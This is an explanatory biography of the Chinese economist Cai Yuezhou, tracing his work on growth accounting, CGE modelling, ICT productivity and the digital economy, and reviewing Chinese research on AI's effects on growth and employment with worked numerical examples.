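# Cai Yuezhou: career and work of a Chinese economist of technology and the digital economy

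## From company accountant to CASS economist, 1996–2008

Cai Yuezhou (蔡跃洲) is a Chinese economist who studies technology, productivity and the digital economy. He works at the Institute of Quantitative and Technical Economics (IQTE), part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing. By October 2026 he was the institute's deputy director. Searches for Chinese economists on AI and jobs more often return Cai Fang (蔡昉), a different economist at CASS who studies labour.

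Cai Yuezhou came to artificial intelligence by way of productivity research, and in particular through growth accounting. This method splits the growth of an economy's output into a part that comes from more capital, a part that comes from more labour, and a remainder:

output growth = (α × capital growth) + ((1 − α) × labour growth) + TFP growth

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. TFP is total factor productivity, the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Suppose output grows by 8% in a year, capital by 10% and labour by 1%, and capital and labour each receive half of national income. Capital then accounts for 5 percentage points of growth, labour for half a point and TFP for the other 2.5. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder rather than observed directly,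 it includes the effects of better technology and management, along with any errors in the other figures.

In this equation, firms' purchases of a new technology add to capital, and the technology may also add to TFP by making the rest of the economy more productive. In the 2010s Cai estimated both effects for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in China. The question of how large each effect is also applies to AI.

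### CASS and its institute for quantitative economics

The government created CASS in May 1977 by splitting the social sciences off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CASS is a ministry-level body under the State Council, China's cabinet, and one of its main functions is to advise politicians. Between December 2002 and April 2016, 32 CASS scholars briefed study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, more than twice as many as from any other institution. Chen Daoyin, a former professor at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, sees CASS more as a body that formulates party ideology than as a place of scholarship.

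IQTE was founded a few years later, when Chinese officials had begun to want numbers. In *Yesterday, today and tomorrow of China's quantitative economics*, the economist Wu Jiapei (2008) recalled that Ma Hong, then president of CASS, asked him in 1982 to prepare the new institute. It combined two existing research sections, one for quantitative economics and one for modern management, with an existing institute of technical economics, a Chinese discipline that appraises the costs and returns of technologies and investment projects. Wu had just returned from the University of Pennsylvania, where he had worked under Lawrence Klein, who won the Nobel prize in 1980 for his econometric forecasting models. That same year, Klein and six other American economists had taught a seven-week course at Beijing's Summer Palace for about 100 Chinese students.

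Much of the demand for this work came from government. According to Wu, the State Council's leaders required figures and quantitative analysis in every report sent to them, and returned reports without any. Government offices at every level and some enterprises drew up input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Only Japan did so on a larger scale. Planning departments set up forecasting units, and many of the units' staff rose to senior posts.

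Advising the state was still IQTE's stated purpose after Cai had worked there for some years. The institute's development report, *中国社会科学院数量经济与技术经济研究所发展报告* (2011), edited by Wang Tongsan and He Dexu, has the stated aim of serving as a think tank and advising on party and government decisions. Its editors also hoped to inform the public and other researchers. An economist at IQTE therefore writes from inside the state, with officials among his first readers, which affects how to read Cai's publications on policy.

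### Education and first posts

Cai worked as a company accountant before he went into research. His CV, which the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences posted as *蔡跃洲* (2022), gives the following record up to 2008.

| Dates | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| July 1996 – September 1997 | Guangxin Industry and Trading Company, Jiangxi Copper Group | Accountant in charge of cost control |
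| July 2000 – August 2002 | China Orient Asset Management Corporation | Project manager, debt management |
| 2005 | Graduate School of CASS | PhD in economics |
| July 2005 – November 2006 | Ministry of Finance | Section chief, macroeconomic forecasting |
| November 2005 – October 2007 | CASS Institute of Economics | Postdoctoral researcher |
| July 2006 onwards | IQTE | Researcher (senior research fellow by 2022) |
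| December 2007 – October 2008 | University of Western Ontario, Canada | Postdoctoral researcher under John Whalley |

Several of these dates overlap. From July to November 2006, Cai was at the ministry, the Institute of Economics and IQTE, at least on paper, and there is no explanation in the CV. Most likely, he held the postdoctoral position alongside salaried posts, first at the ministry and then at IQTE.

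The CV has no entry between September 1997 and July 2000. A master's degree would fit that period, but the CV lists no degree before the doctorate and no doctoral supervisor. Wang Tongsan, whom Wu identified as president of the national society for quantitative economics, was publishing with Cai within months of the doctorate, but this does not establish that he supervised it.

Both company jobs involved judging whether a business was sound. China Orient is one of four firms the state created in 1999 to take bad loans off its largest banks, and Cai vetted and supervised projects to dispose of such loans. While there, he published his first English-language paper, on rating companies' financial health.

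Cai and Wu Wenjiang's *Synthetic Financial Evaluation by a Method of Combining DEA with AHP* (2001) combined two techniques from operations research. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), an analyst compares criteria two at a time, deciding for instance how much more liquidity matters than profit margins, and calculates a weight for each criterion from all the comparisons. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) compares firms with the best performers among them. It gives each firm the weights on inputs and outputs that maximise its score, provided that no firm scores above 1 under the same weights. A firm that still scores below 1 performs worse than some combination of its peers.

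Cai and Wu first used AHP to condense a set of basic financial indices into four broader indices of a firm's abilities, then applied DEA to those four to assess the financial position of companies within one industry. Condensing the indices first helps because with many indices and few firms, almost every firm comes out best on some measure, and DEA can't distinguish well between them. But the AHP weights depend on the analyst's judgement, which therefore shapes the data before the comparison begins. DEA is also one of economists' standard tools for measuring productivity, a field Cai began working in some years later.

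### Fiscal policy and income distribution

At the Ministry of Finance, Cai's duties were forecasting, researching fiscal policy and building a "fiscal CGE model". A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model is a set of equations for a whole economy, which a computer solves to show how a change in one part affects the rest.

The modeller begins with a table of all the payments in a base year, covering what industries buy from each other, what households earn and spend, and what the government collects and pays out. China's input–output tables supply much of this data. The modeller then writes equations in which firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, households divide their income among goods according to prices, and the government taxes and spends by fixed rules. Calibration sets the parameters so that the equations reproduce the base-year table exactly. To estimate the effect of a policy,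 the modeller changes a tax or a subsidy, and the computer searches for new prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. The estimated effect is the difference between this solution and the base-year one.

Cai applied this method to public spending on farming in "An Analysis on Fiscal Support for Agriculture-related Problems by CGE model", which the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics lists in volume 33 of its *Journal of Finance and Economics*. Farm support suits a general equilibrium model because so much of its effect falls outside the farm budget. If a subsidy leads farmers to grow more, food prices fall, and part of the benefit passes to urban consumers. Some workers who would have left for the cities stay on the land. Funding the subsidy with a higher tax on industry would eliminate jobs that rural migrants might have taken.

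A well-known weakness of CGE models is that their results can depend on the figures chosen for how strongly people respond to prices. Data from a single base year can't supply these figures, so the modeller must take them from other studies or assume them. The models are better for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes, and Chinese officials wanted them for comparison. Wang, Li and Li (2001), of the State Council's Development Research Center, explained in *Two Decades of Experience of Policy Modeling of DRC* that their modelling concentrated on policy analysis because the centre existed to advise the government. They also admitted that China had come late to such models. Cai did the same kind of work in his ministry post.

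In 2006, Cai and Wang Tongsan published two papers on how income distribution affects what a country invests in. In one, they built a theoretical model with three sectors, in which a modern economy exists alongside a traditional rural one. In the other, they tested data from the period since China's economic reforms began in the late 1970s. They used cointegration analysis to check whether two series keep a stable long-run relationship, and Granger tests to check whether past values of one series help predict another.

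They found that a widening income gap among urban households raised both heavy industry's share of investment and the rate of economic growth. The gap within the countryside had no significant effect on the pattern of investment. One standard explanation for the urban result is that richer households save a larger share of their income, which funds more investment. But a Granger test establishes only that one thing precedes and predicts another. A government drive to build heavy industry could have widened urban pay gaps and raised growth by itself, and the test might not distinguish that from an effect of the income gap.

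In July 2007 Wang and Cai published "Policy Recommendations for Balancing Income Distribution" in the journal *China Economist*, so they evidently did not take faster growth as an argument for inequality. Their later joint work, which the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also lists, turned to the international side of China's economy: a 2009 conference paper on an East Asian monetary system, and a chapter on the causes of China's high savings rate for a book that Whalley edited.

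Cai then wrote about whether the state budget corrects the gap. Three more of his articles in the *Journal of Finance and Economics* concern public finance. The first, in volume 34, examines how fiscal institutions and policies affected income distribution at different stages of China's development. The second, in volume 35, uses a breakdown of rural households' income by source to study whether the government's economic stimulus package could get them to spend more. The third, in volume 36, compares the stages at which income is distributed, and its title refers to "Fiscal Redistribution Failure".

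### Trade and climate agreements with Whalley and Riezman

In December 2007 Cai went to Canada to work under John Whalley, who had helped turn general equilibrium theory into a practical tool for studying taxes and trade. Cai was well suited to the work because he had built a CGE model for a finance ministry. The two worked with Raymond Riezman of the University of Iowa on a study of climate negotiations. They circulated a working paper in 2009 and published the final version as *International trade and the negotiability of global climate change agreements* (Cai, Riezman and Whalley, 2013). Cai also published a Chinese-language article on the same subject, with numerical general equilibrium simulations, in volume 36 of the *Journal of Finance and Economics*.

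The question was when an individual country has reason to join a global deal to cut carbon emissions. In the model, a country cuts emissions by consuming less of the good it produces. Its people are worse off because they consume less, but better off because global temperatures fall. The country's willingness to take part depends on which effect is larger.

Cai and colleagues found that larger countries are more likely to participate. If a country responsible for 20% of world emissions cuts its own by a tenth, world emissions fall by 2%. The same proportional cut by a country responsible for 1% lowers them by only 0.1%, so it gains almost nothing from its own effort. A longer time horizon also increases willingness to join, as one would expect, since cuts have an immediate cost and the benefit of a cooler climate builds up over decades.

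Their third finding was that trade makes agreements more likely. When a country produces less of its export good, the good becomes scarcer on world markets and its price rises relative to the price of the country's imports. Cai and colleagues write in their summary that this improvement in the terms of trade mitigates the loss from producing less. For example, a country might export 100 units and trade each for one unit of imports. If it cuts exports to 90 and their price rises by 4%, those 90 units buy 93.6 units of imports, so the country gives up 6.4 units instead of 10.

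This runs against the common worry that production will move to countries with no carbon limits. Which effect is larger depends on how easily one country's goods can replace another's. If each country makes distinctive goods, buyers cannot go elsewhere and the exporter gets a higher price. Many countries make steel and cement, so when one cuts output, producers elsewhere expand and most of the price gain disappears. The model also treats a cut in emissions as a cut in output. A country that can replace coal with wind or nuclear power can reduce emissions more cheaply, and it would get less help from the terms of trade because its exports need not shrink. The price gain is also partly a transfer, since trading partners pay more for the same goods. A small exporter with no influence over world prices would receive little of it.

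## Measuring productivity and information technology, 2009–2017

After his time in Canada, Cai returned to the performance of Chinese banks, a subject he knew from his years vetting bad-loan projects at China Orient. In September 2009, he and Guo Meijun published "Empirical Study on Total Factor Productivity of China's Listed Commercial Banks" in *Economic Research Journal* (经济研究), one of the country's leading economics journals. His CV at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences lists it first among six key papers in Chinese. The next two on the list appeared in the same journal and measure productivity across the whole economy. The 2015 paper studies information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and telecommunications equipment. The 2017 paper divides growth in total factor productivity into technical and structural effects.

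### Productivity in banks

A bank's productivity is hard to measure because economists disagree about what a bank produces. Some treat deposits as an input that banks turn into loans, while others treat them as an output because banks provide safekeeping and payment services. Reckless lending also raises a bank's output this year but causes losses some years later, so measuring output only by the volume of lending makes a reckless bank look productive. This mattered in China, where the state had moved large amounts of bad debt off the biggest banks' books before they listed on the stock market.

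Chinese studies of bank efficiency relied heavily on DEA, the method Cai had applied to companies in 2001. Researchers combine DEA with the Malmquist index to follow productivity over time. The index splits a firm's productivity growth into its progress in catching up with the best performers and the best performers' own progress.

In an invented example with one input and one output, the best bank produces 10 units of output per unit of input in the first year and 10.4 in the second. A weaker bank goes from 8 to 9.36. Its score relative to the best bank rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a 12.5% gain from catching up, and the best bank's improvement contributes another 4%. Multiplying 1.125 by 1.04 gives 1.17, so the weaker bank's TFP grows by 17%.

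Later researchers thought most of this literature oversimplified banking. *中国上市银行效率与全要素生产率再研究* (2015), which cites Cai and Guo, covers 16 listed banks from 2004 to 2012. It models banking as two linked stages and counts bad loans as an unwanted output. State-owned banks were still relatively inefficient, but TFP rose through both better technology and catching up. The study attributes this growth mainly to the conversion of state banks into shareholding companies and their stock-market listing from 2003 onwards. The estimates also depended heavily on the treatment of slack, the waste that remains in particular inputs after DEA has scaled all of them down in the same proportion.

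### Technological revolutions and innovation statistics

In 2014 and 2015 Cai began to publish on innovation, the source of much of the technical progress that TFP is meant to measure. He wrote a short paper on innovation rankings with Aoife Hanley for *Applied Economics Letters*, and a more ambitious article on renewable energy with Li Ping. The latter is the most recent of the six articles that the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics lists under his name in its *Journal of Finance and Economics*, and the only one about innovation.

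Cai and Li (2014), in *Transformation of Techno-economic Paradigm and Technological Innovation of Renewable Energy Industries*, took the idea of a techno-economic paradigm from the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who saw innovation as the main force driving capitalism, and worked within that tradition. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, defines a technological revolution as a cluster of related breakthroughs, usually built around an input that becomes cheap and is useful almost everywhere, such as oil or the microchip. The paradigm is the set of best practices that firms gradually work out for using the new technologies. Perez counts five revolutions since the 1770s, most recently in information technology.

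Cai and Li reviewed these revolutions and then considered whether renewable energy could bring about another. Mathews (2012) had already asked this in *The renewable energies technology surge*, arguing against the view that existing equipment and institutions lock economies into fossil fuels. A good argument for a renewable energy revolution is that solar panels and wind turbines are manufactured goods, so they get cheaper as factories gain experience, while coal and oil have to be extracted from the ground. A good argument against it is that solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so most firms that switch don't need to reorganise their work as they did for computers. Revolutions are also much easier to identify after they have happened. Cai later described a new generation of information technology, including AI, as the sixth revolution.

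The article also moved away from his climate model with Riezman and Whalley, in which cutting emissions meant producing less. In a theory of technological revolutions, cleaner energy can be a source of growth.

*Research Commercialization* (Cai 2015), his other innovation paper from this period, was about statistics. Chinese officials and journalists often complained that too little of the country's research reached the market. Cai attributed much of the confusion in this debate to a lack of agreement on what counted as a research result and how to survey its use. He argued that the core of the problem was the applied research of universities and public institutes.

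The measured rate of commercialisation depends heavily on which research results are counted. Suppose a university produces 100 results, of which 30 have a practical application and 15 reach the market. Its rate is 15% if all the results are counted and 50% if only the applied ones are. Cai found that developed countries had largely agreed on indicators and had run large surveys, but the survey results were not comparable between countries. Chinese researchers had concentrated on evaluation methods and were well behind on indicators and surveys. He recommended that China do this basic work and improve the relevant laws and policies.

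### The substitution and pervasiveness effects of ICT

Perez's theory implies that the microchip changed the whole economy, but it doesn't quantify the change. Cai and Zhang Junnan (张钧南) tried to measure this change for China in "The Substitution and Pervasiveness Effects of ICT on China's Economic Growth", published in December 2015. The substitution effect is growth from firms replacing other inputs with ICT as it gets cheaper. The pervasiveness effect (渗透效应) is growth from ICT spreading through the economy and raising TFP.

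For the calculation, Cai and Zhang used the growth accounting framework of Dale Jorgenson, a Harvard economist who had applied it to computers in the United States. His version treats ICT as a separate kind of capital:

output growth = (ICT share × ICT capital growth) + (other capital share × other capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + TFP growth

The shares are again shares of national income.

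Nobody can observe how much income a firm's computers earn, so economists estimate it from what a year's use of them costs:

annual cost of use = purchase price × (rate of return + depreciation rate − rate of price increase)

In an invented example, the required return is 8%. A building that loses 3% of its value to wear each year, while building prices rise by 2%, costs 9 yuan a year for every 100 yuan of purchase price. A computer that loses 30% to wear, while computer prices fall by 15%, costs 53 yuan. Firms will buy the computer only if they expect it to earn that much, so a small stock of ICT can account for a noticeable share of income.

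Estimating the quantity of ICT capital also takes several steps. *The Impact of ICT Capital Services on Economic Growth and Energy Efficiency* (2023), which cites Cai and Zhang, starts from annual investment, removes equipment that firms have retired, adjusts the rest for efficiency lost with age, and puts a price on the services of what remains. For China even the first step is difficult, because the official statistics have no separate series for ICT investment. Cai and Zhang had to deal with this gap seven years before Liang, Wu and Fukao (2022) used input–output tables to fill it for 1978 to 2018 in *Estimation of China's Investment in ICT Assets and Accumulated ICT Capital Stock*.

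The following example is invented. An economy's output grows by 9% in a year.

| Source of growth | Share of income | Growth of input | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT capital | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points |
| Other capital | 45% | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Labour | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| TFP (remainder) | – | – | 3.0 points |

The substitution effect is the 1.0 point in the first row. The name is slightly too narrow, since the figure also covers ICT capital that replaces nothing, such as computers bought for a new office.

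The pervasiveness effect would appear somewhere in the 3.0 points attributed to TFP, not in the first row. Growth accounting assumes that firms buy equipment until the last purchase only just pays for itself, so the first row credits ICT only with what its owners earn from it. If a retailer's suppliers install better stock-control software, for example, deliveries become more reliable and the retailer throws away less food without having bought any software itself. Its output rises but its measured inputs do not, so the gain can only appear in the accounts as TFP.

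Those 3.0 points also contain the gains from market reforms and foreign know-how, and from better schooling if the labour figures count only heads.

Measurement errors also end up in the remainder, TFP. If ICT capital in the example really grew by 30%, it contributed 1.5 points and TFP contributed 2.5. This correction moves half a point from the remainder to the substitution effect, although the economy itself hasn't changed. If the official figures understated inflation by one point, output grew by 8% and TFP by 2%. Economists have long worried that China's figures understate inflation. Alwyn Young argued in 2003 that Chinese enterprises had systematically done so, and after his corrections TFP outside agriculture had grown by only 1.4% a year between 1978 and 1998.

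So the remainder can't prove that ICT caused anything. It only loosely limits how large the effect is likely to be, because a fall in productivity elsewhere could hide part of a gain from ICT. For better evidence, economists usually test whether TFP rises faster in the industries or regions that use more ICT. This comparison can overstate the effect, because well-managed industries may buy more computers and also improve faster for other reasons. It can also understate the effect, because one industry's software may raise TFP in all the others, including those that use little ICT. The most convincing tests use differences in timing, such as when some regions get broadband before others for reasons unrelated to their growth prospects.

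In *新工业革命* (The New Industrial Revolution), Huang Qunhui, He Jun and colleagues found that China's stock of ICT capital grew almost thirtyfold between 1987 and 2010, but put its direct contribution to growth from 2000 to 2010 at only 0.32%. They probably mean percentage points a year, because they compare the figure with the level in most developed Western countries in the early 1990s. They estimated ICT's effect on economy-wide TFP at below 0.3%.

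TFP, however, grew clearly faster in industries that used ICT heavily than in those that did not, and the gap was widening. Huang and He concluded that these spillovers were ICT's most important contribution, and that China would gain more from spreading the use of ICT than from building up the industry that makes it. Their conclusion is plausible, since firms often need years to reorganise around a new technology. But because it rests on the gap between industries, it is open to the objection about good management.

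Economists who study how industries are connected have also used Cai and Zhang's distinction. Huang, Nan and Khan cite Cai and Zhang's paper in *Has the ICT sector become the engine of China's economic growth?* for spillovers both within the sector that produces ICT and across the sectors that use it.

### Technical and structural effects

"The Technical & Structural Effects of TFP Growth", which Cai and Fu Yifu (付一夫) published in January 2017, distinguishes two sources of TFP growth using data for China's whole economy and for its separate industries. The technical effect comes from improvement within industries, and the structural effect comes from capital and labour moving between them, which can raise TFP even if no industry improves.

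Another invented example shows the structural effect alone. An economy has two sectors, with productivity of 1 and 3, and each uses half of all inputs, so average productivity is 2.0. A tenth of all inputs then moves from the less productive sector to the more productive one, leaving them with 40% and 60%. The average is now (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 3) = 2.2, a rise of 10%, although productivity within each sector has not changed.

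If nothing had moved between sectors and each sector had improved by 0.2, the average would also have reached 2.2. Cai and Fu therefore needed data by industry to tell the two cases apart.

In practice both happen at once, and the two effects then do not add up to the whole increase. Suppose inputs move as before and productivity in the better sector also rises from 3 to 3.4. The average rises to 2.44. Improvement at the old shares explains 0.2 of the increase, and movement at the old productivity levels explains another 0.2. The remaining 0.04 arises because inputs moved into a sector that was improving, and the researcher has to decide how to classify it.

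The distinction matters for forecasts because movement between sectors can raise productivity only while inputs remain in the weaker sector. In the example, the gains end permanently when the average reaches 3.0. China had grown for decades as people left farms for factories. If much of its TFP growth came from this movement, that growth would slow as the countryside emptied, unless industries began to improve faster. Movement between sectors can also lower productivity when workers leave manufacturing for less productive services. Chinese leaders were interested in the same problem, and the report to the Communist Party's 19th congress in October 2017 called for higher TFP.

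Economists disagreed about how much China had gained from such movement. In a 2007 study of manufacturing, Li Xiaoping and Lu Xianxiang had concluded that productivity growth came from within industries and that the supposed bonus from reallocation was not significant. The disagreement may partly reflect scope, since a study of manufacturing alone leaves out the move from farm to factory.

The measure can also overstate the gain from moving workers between industries. An industry can look productive because the state protects it from competition and it charges high prices. Moving workers into it would raise the measured structural effect without making the country much richer. New arrivals may also produce less than the average worker already there, in which case the example's gain of 0.2 is too high.

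Harry Wu and David Liang (2017) brought the two questions together in *Accounting for the Role of Information and Communication Technology in China's Productivity Growth*. They also used Jorgenson's framework and covered 1981 to 2012. Because they could not measure ICT assets directly, they grouped China's industries by criteria that Jorgenson and others had used for the United States. They then estimated how much each group contributed and how much came from movement between groups.

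Industries that made ICT and manufacturers that used it heavily together accounted for 29% of GDP growth and 149% of TFP growth. TFP grew by 0.83% a year. These industries contributed about 1.24 percentage points and the rest of the economy subtracted about 0.41, which is why their share exceeds 100%. Movement of labour between industries raised TFP, while misallocated capital and falling productivity in services that made little use of ICT lowered it. Combining the labour and capital effects into a single structural effect would hide that they had opposite signs. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of ICT in China's Growth*, repeated the exercise with the new estimates of ICT assets by industry.

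Estimates of TFP's total contribution to China's growth differ widely. Wu and Liang's figures imply that it was about 9%. *Measuring TFP Contribution to Economic Growth in China* (2014), a working paper from the People's Bank of China, estimates more than 30% for 1978 to 2012, nearly the same years, using a method that lets the weights on capital and labour change over time. With growth of 9.4% a year, a pervasiveness effect or a structural effect could account for less than one percentage point of annual growth under the first estimate and almost three under the second. This uncertainty is larger than most estimates of ICT's contribution, and it affects Cai's decompositions as much as others.

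Cai later reached a less favourable view of ICT manufacturing. In *数字经济热潮下中国ICT制造业的发展质量及区域特征* (2019), Chen Nan and Cai applied DEA and the Malmquist index to the industry in China's provinces. They found that it had grown quickly, but its TFP had lagged and its average level of technology had fallen. Inland provinces made larger gains after 2005, as production moved there from the coast. TFP fell clearly in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Chen and Cai attributed Guangdong's decline to the expansion of low- and mid-range production, and pointed to high costs in Beijing and Shanghai, although technology also spread from those two cities to their neighbours.

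Their result is hard to reconcile with Wu and Liang's, in which ICT makers were among the main sources of productivity growth. Different years and methods probably explain some of the gap. Prices may explain more of it, since electronics get cheaper and better every year, and a study that doesn't fully adjust for this will understate output. Factories rarely lose technical knowledge, so a measured fall in technology more likely reflects rising costs or a shift towards simple assembly.

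## Turning to the digital economy and AI, 2018–2022

Until 2016, China's core academic journals never published more than 22 papers a year on the digital economy. *Review of Digital Economy Research in China* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) found that the number began to grow exponentially in 2018 and was highest in 2021, the last full year it covered. Cai moved into the field during this boom and became head of IQTE's digital economy research office.

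In a book chapter on the "new generation" of ICT, Cai grouped AI with the internet and big data. He argued that combining these technologies with the rest of the economy eventually speeds up growth and changes the mix of industries. To explain how, he traced the effects of their technical and economic traits at three levels. Growth and industrial structure were also the subjects of his earlier papers with Zhang Junnan and Fu Yifu.

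Treating AI as a form of ICT lets economists reuse the ICT equations. But AI systems, unlike earlier computers, can learn tasks for which nobody has written instructions. If that difference is large, the history of computers is a poor guide to AI's effects, especially on jobs.

### The 2019 article with Chen Nan

Cai's central article on AI from these years is 新技术革命下人工智能与高质量增长、高质量就业 ("Artificial Intelligence, High-Quality Growth, and High-Quality Employment under the New Technological Revolution"). He wrote it with Chen Nan, his co-author on the study of ICT manufacturing, and published it in May 2019 in the *Journal of Quantitative & Technical Economics*, which IQTE publishes.

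That was three and a half years before ChatGPT was released. Most AI in commercial use at the time recognised faces and speech or recommended products, and much of economists' evidence on automation and jobs came from industrial robots.

Both "high-quality" phrases in the title are policy language. The party's 19th congress announced in 2017 that China was moving from rapid growth to high-quality development, which relies more on productivity and less on adding capital and labour. Fuller and higher-quality employment was also an official goal, and Gong Liutang (2021) lists it among the main aims of the five-year plan that began in 2021. Researchers on AI and jobs in China still cite the article, as Zhang, Li and Ding do in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment Quality* (2026).

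Other Chinese work on AI also often starts from a technology's traits, as Cai's chapter does. In *人工智能赋能新质生产力*, Qi Yudong and Shen Tianyang (2024) describe AI as pervasive, synergistic, substitutive and creative. Two of these terms match the pervasiveness and substitution effects that Cai and Zhang estimated for ICT in 2015. Qi and Shen did not necessarily take them from Cai, since economists had called general-purpose technologies pervasive since the 1990s.

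The four traits affect different terms of the growth-accounting equation. Substitution means that firms buy AI to do work that people or other machines did before, which raises the contribution of capital. Synergy means that AI makes other inputs more productive, for example by scheduling a factory's existing machines so that they stand idle less often, and this gain is counted in TFP. Pervasiveness determines how many industries benefit. A saving of 10% in an industry that produces 2% of national output adds 0.2% to the total, while the same saving across half the economy adds 5%.

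Creativity could matter most in the long run, because the other gains end once firms have adopted the technology. If AI also speeds up research, it can make new technologies arrive more often, and growth could stay higher for much longer. Chen and Cai returned to innovation in a 2022 article. Liu Da and colleagues (2025), in *供应链视角下人工智能的溢出效应与就业布局重构*, cite it for the argument that AI makes innovation more efficient by searching and analysing complex data quickly, which shortens research and development.

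Growth that is high-quality by the official definition does not guarantee better jobs, and it could leave workers poorer. Growth accounting takes capital's and labour's shares of income from the data, and automation can change those shares. If automation cut labour's share of national income from 50% to 45%, total pay would fall unless national income rose by more than 11%.

### Jobs after large language models

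The effect of AI on the number of jobs depends on how much demand grows when costs fall. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and AI takes over a fifth of their work, so that 80 workers can make the same amount. The firm will again need 100 workers if lower prices raise sales by 25%, but only 88 if sales rise by 10%. The other 12 have to find work elsewhere, perhaps in industries where customers now spend the money they save.

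In 2019 the standard worry was about the middle of the labour market. The economists David Autor and David Dorn had shown in 2013 that computers replaced routine work such as bookkeeping and assembly, much of it moderately paid, while low-paid service jobs grew. Caixin's *Beware AI's 'Dumbbell Effect' on Jobs* (2025) gives a similar warning about China, arguing that AI squeezes out mid-skill jobs and raises demand at the top and bottom. It cites data from the recruitment platform Zhaopin, where AI-sector job postings rose by 3% over the first three quarters of 2025 and the number of job seekers rose by 39%, or about 35% more applicants per posting. These figures suggest more competition for jobs in the AI sector, but they are weak evidence about mid-skill workers in general because they cover only that sector.

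Better evidence comes from job advertisements across the economy. Yu Linhui and colleagues (2024) found that AI reduced Chinese firms' demand for routine occupations and increased it for non-routine ones, mainly managers and technical staff. They also found that AI created new kinds of job and that firms using more AI paid higher average wages. This is close to the hopeful reading of the 2019 paper's title, at least for people with the right skills. They submitted their paper in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, so their data can hardly reflect firms' use of large language models.

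These models shifted the pressure on jobs towards professional work. In *人工智能对劳动力市场的影响*, Jia Peng and Du Yang (2024), of CASS's institute for population and labour economics, used a survey of urban workers in China and found that AI affected professional and technical staff most and factory workers less. They still thought AI was unlikely to have a significant effect on China's overall employment in the short run. They contrasted China with the United States, where more people do cognitive work that AI can do.

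Their finding and Yu's can both be true. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks, but an employer may respond by cutting staff or by hiring more, since each worker can now produce more. Job advertisements show what employers did, though for an earlier generation of AI. Exposure describes the newer technology better but doesn't show whether employers will cut staff or hire.

In 2026, Bai Junfei and co-authors made the most direct challenge to reasoning about AI from robots. They argued that AI's capacity to learn makes the outlook for jobs worse than models from the robot era suggest. Those models usually treat production as a list of tasks. Machines take over some of them, but new tasks appear, and people do these first because no machine has been built for them. A robot welder doesn't learn to inspect its own welds, so the inspector's job is safe until an engineer designs a machine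 for it. A system that can learn a new task from examples might take it over within months, so new tasks would protect workers for a much shorter time.

The strength of this objection depends on how quickly firms adopt AI's capabilities. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, reviewed Chinese and international evidence and concluded that AI's effect on inequality depends on how far firms actually adopt it, which tasks it replaces or improves, workers' skills, how firms reorganise, and institutions. They list several forces that affect labour's share of income, including the Baumol effect, which raises it. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a larger part of their income on services that still need human labour, such as care for the elderly. This effect weakens as AI becomes able to provide more of those services.

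Li and Wang want researchers to measure adoption better and to study young people and entry-level jobs. A firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, so the first losses may not appear as redundancies. Yi Junjian and Zhou Zikun (2026) argue in *人工智能时代的中国人力资本研究* that task models describe what machines and people can do, but do not fully explain changes in employment, skills and pay, which also depend on decisions by firms, workers and families. For instance, if parents expect AI to replace accountants, fewer children will study accounting, and the supply of accountants will fall along with demand.

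Pervasiveness also complicates the evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that when one company adopts AI, employment can also change at its suppliers and customers, by amounts that depend on how digitised those firms are. A study that compares only adopters with non-adopters would miss these changes. Zhang and colleagues found that regional differences in industrial base and ability to absorb technology made the effects of policy more uneven, and they recommend separate AI strategies for different regions.

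On balance, research since 2019 supports the link between AI and growth better than the link between AI and good jobs. Bai's argument is a serious reason to distrust forecasts based on robots, but it concerns only mechanisms, and Chinese data on adoption are too limited to show how far the process has gone.

### How large is the digital economy?

In 2021 Cai and Niu Xinxing (牛新星) published an estimate of the digital economy's value added, which is the value of its output minus that of the goods and services it buys from other industries. *Research on regional digitalization effect and its influencing factors in China* mentions it alongside estimates by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and by Xu and Zhang. CAICT is a research institute under China's industry ministry, and its figures are the most widely quoted.

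Economists faced the same difficulty long before the internet. In 1977 Marc Porat measured the American information economy by dividing it into a primary sector of businesses that sell information goods and services, such as software companies, and a secondary sector, the information work that other organisations do for themselves, such as in a steelmaker's computing department. The secondary sector is much harder to measure because the steelmaker sells steel, and its accounts don't show how much of the steel's value came from computing.

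Chinese researchers make a similar division between "digital industrialisation" (数字产业化), which covers the industries that produce digital goods and services, and "industrial digitisation" (产业数字化), which covers the additional output that other industries gain by using these. Gong puts the two together at 39.2 trillion yuan in 2020, or 38.6% of GDP, up from 14.2% in 2005.

More recent figures for the size of the digital economy depend on how it is defined. *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (National Bureau of Statistics, 2025) counts only the core industries, and 78% of its total comes from applying digital technology and manufacturing digital products. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) and the Peking University HSBC Business School think tank (北大汇丰智库, 2026) use broader measures.

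| Source | Year measured | Value added (trillion yuan) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Statistics, core industries only | 2024 | 14.1 | 10.5% |
| HSBC Business School think tank | 2025 | 34.4 | 24.5% |
| Gong, broad measure | 2020 | 39.2 | 38.6% |
| CAICT, broad measure | 2024 | 59.2 | 43.8% |

The estimates differ mainly in how much they attribute to the use of digital technology in other industries. The think tank puts digital production at 15.9 trillion yuan, about 11% of GDP, close to the statistics bureau's figure for the year before. It adds 18.5 trillion yuan, or 13% of GDP, for the use of digital technology elsewhere. Subtracting the bureau's figure for core industries from CAICT's total leaves roughly 45 trillion yuan, or 33% of GDP, for those industries.

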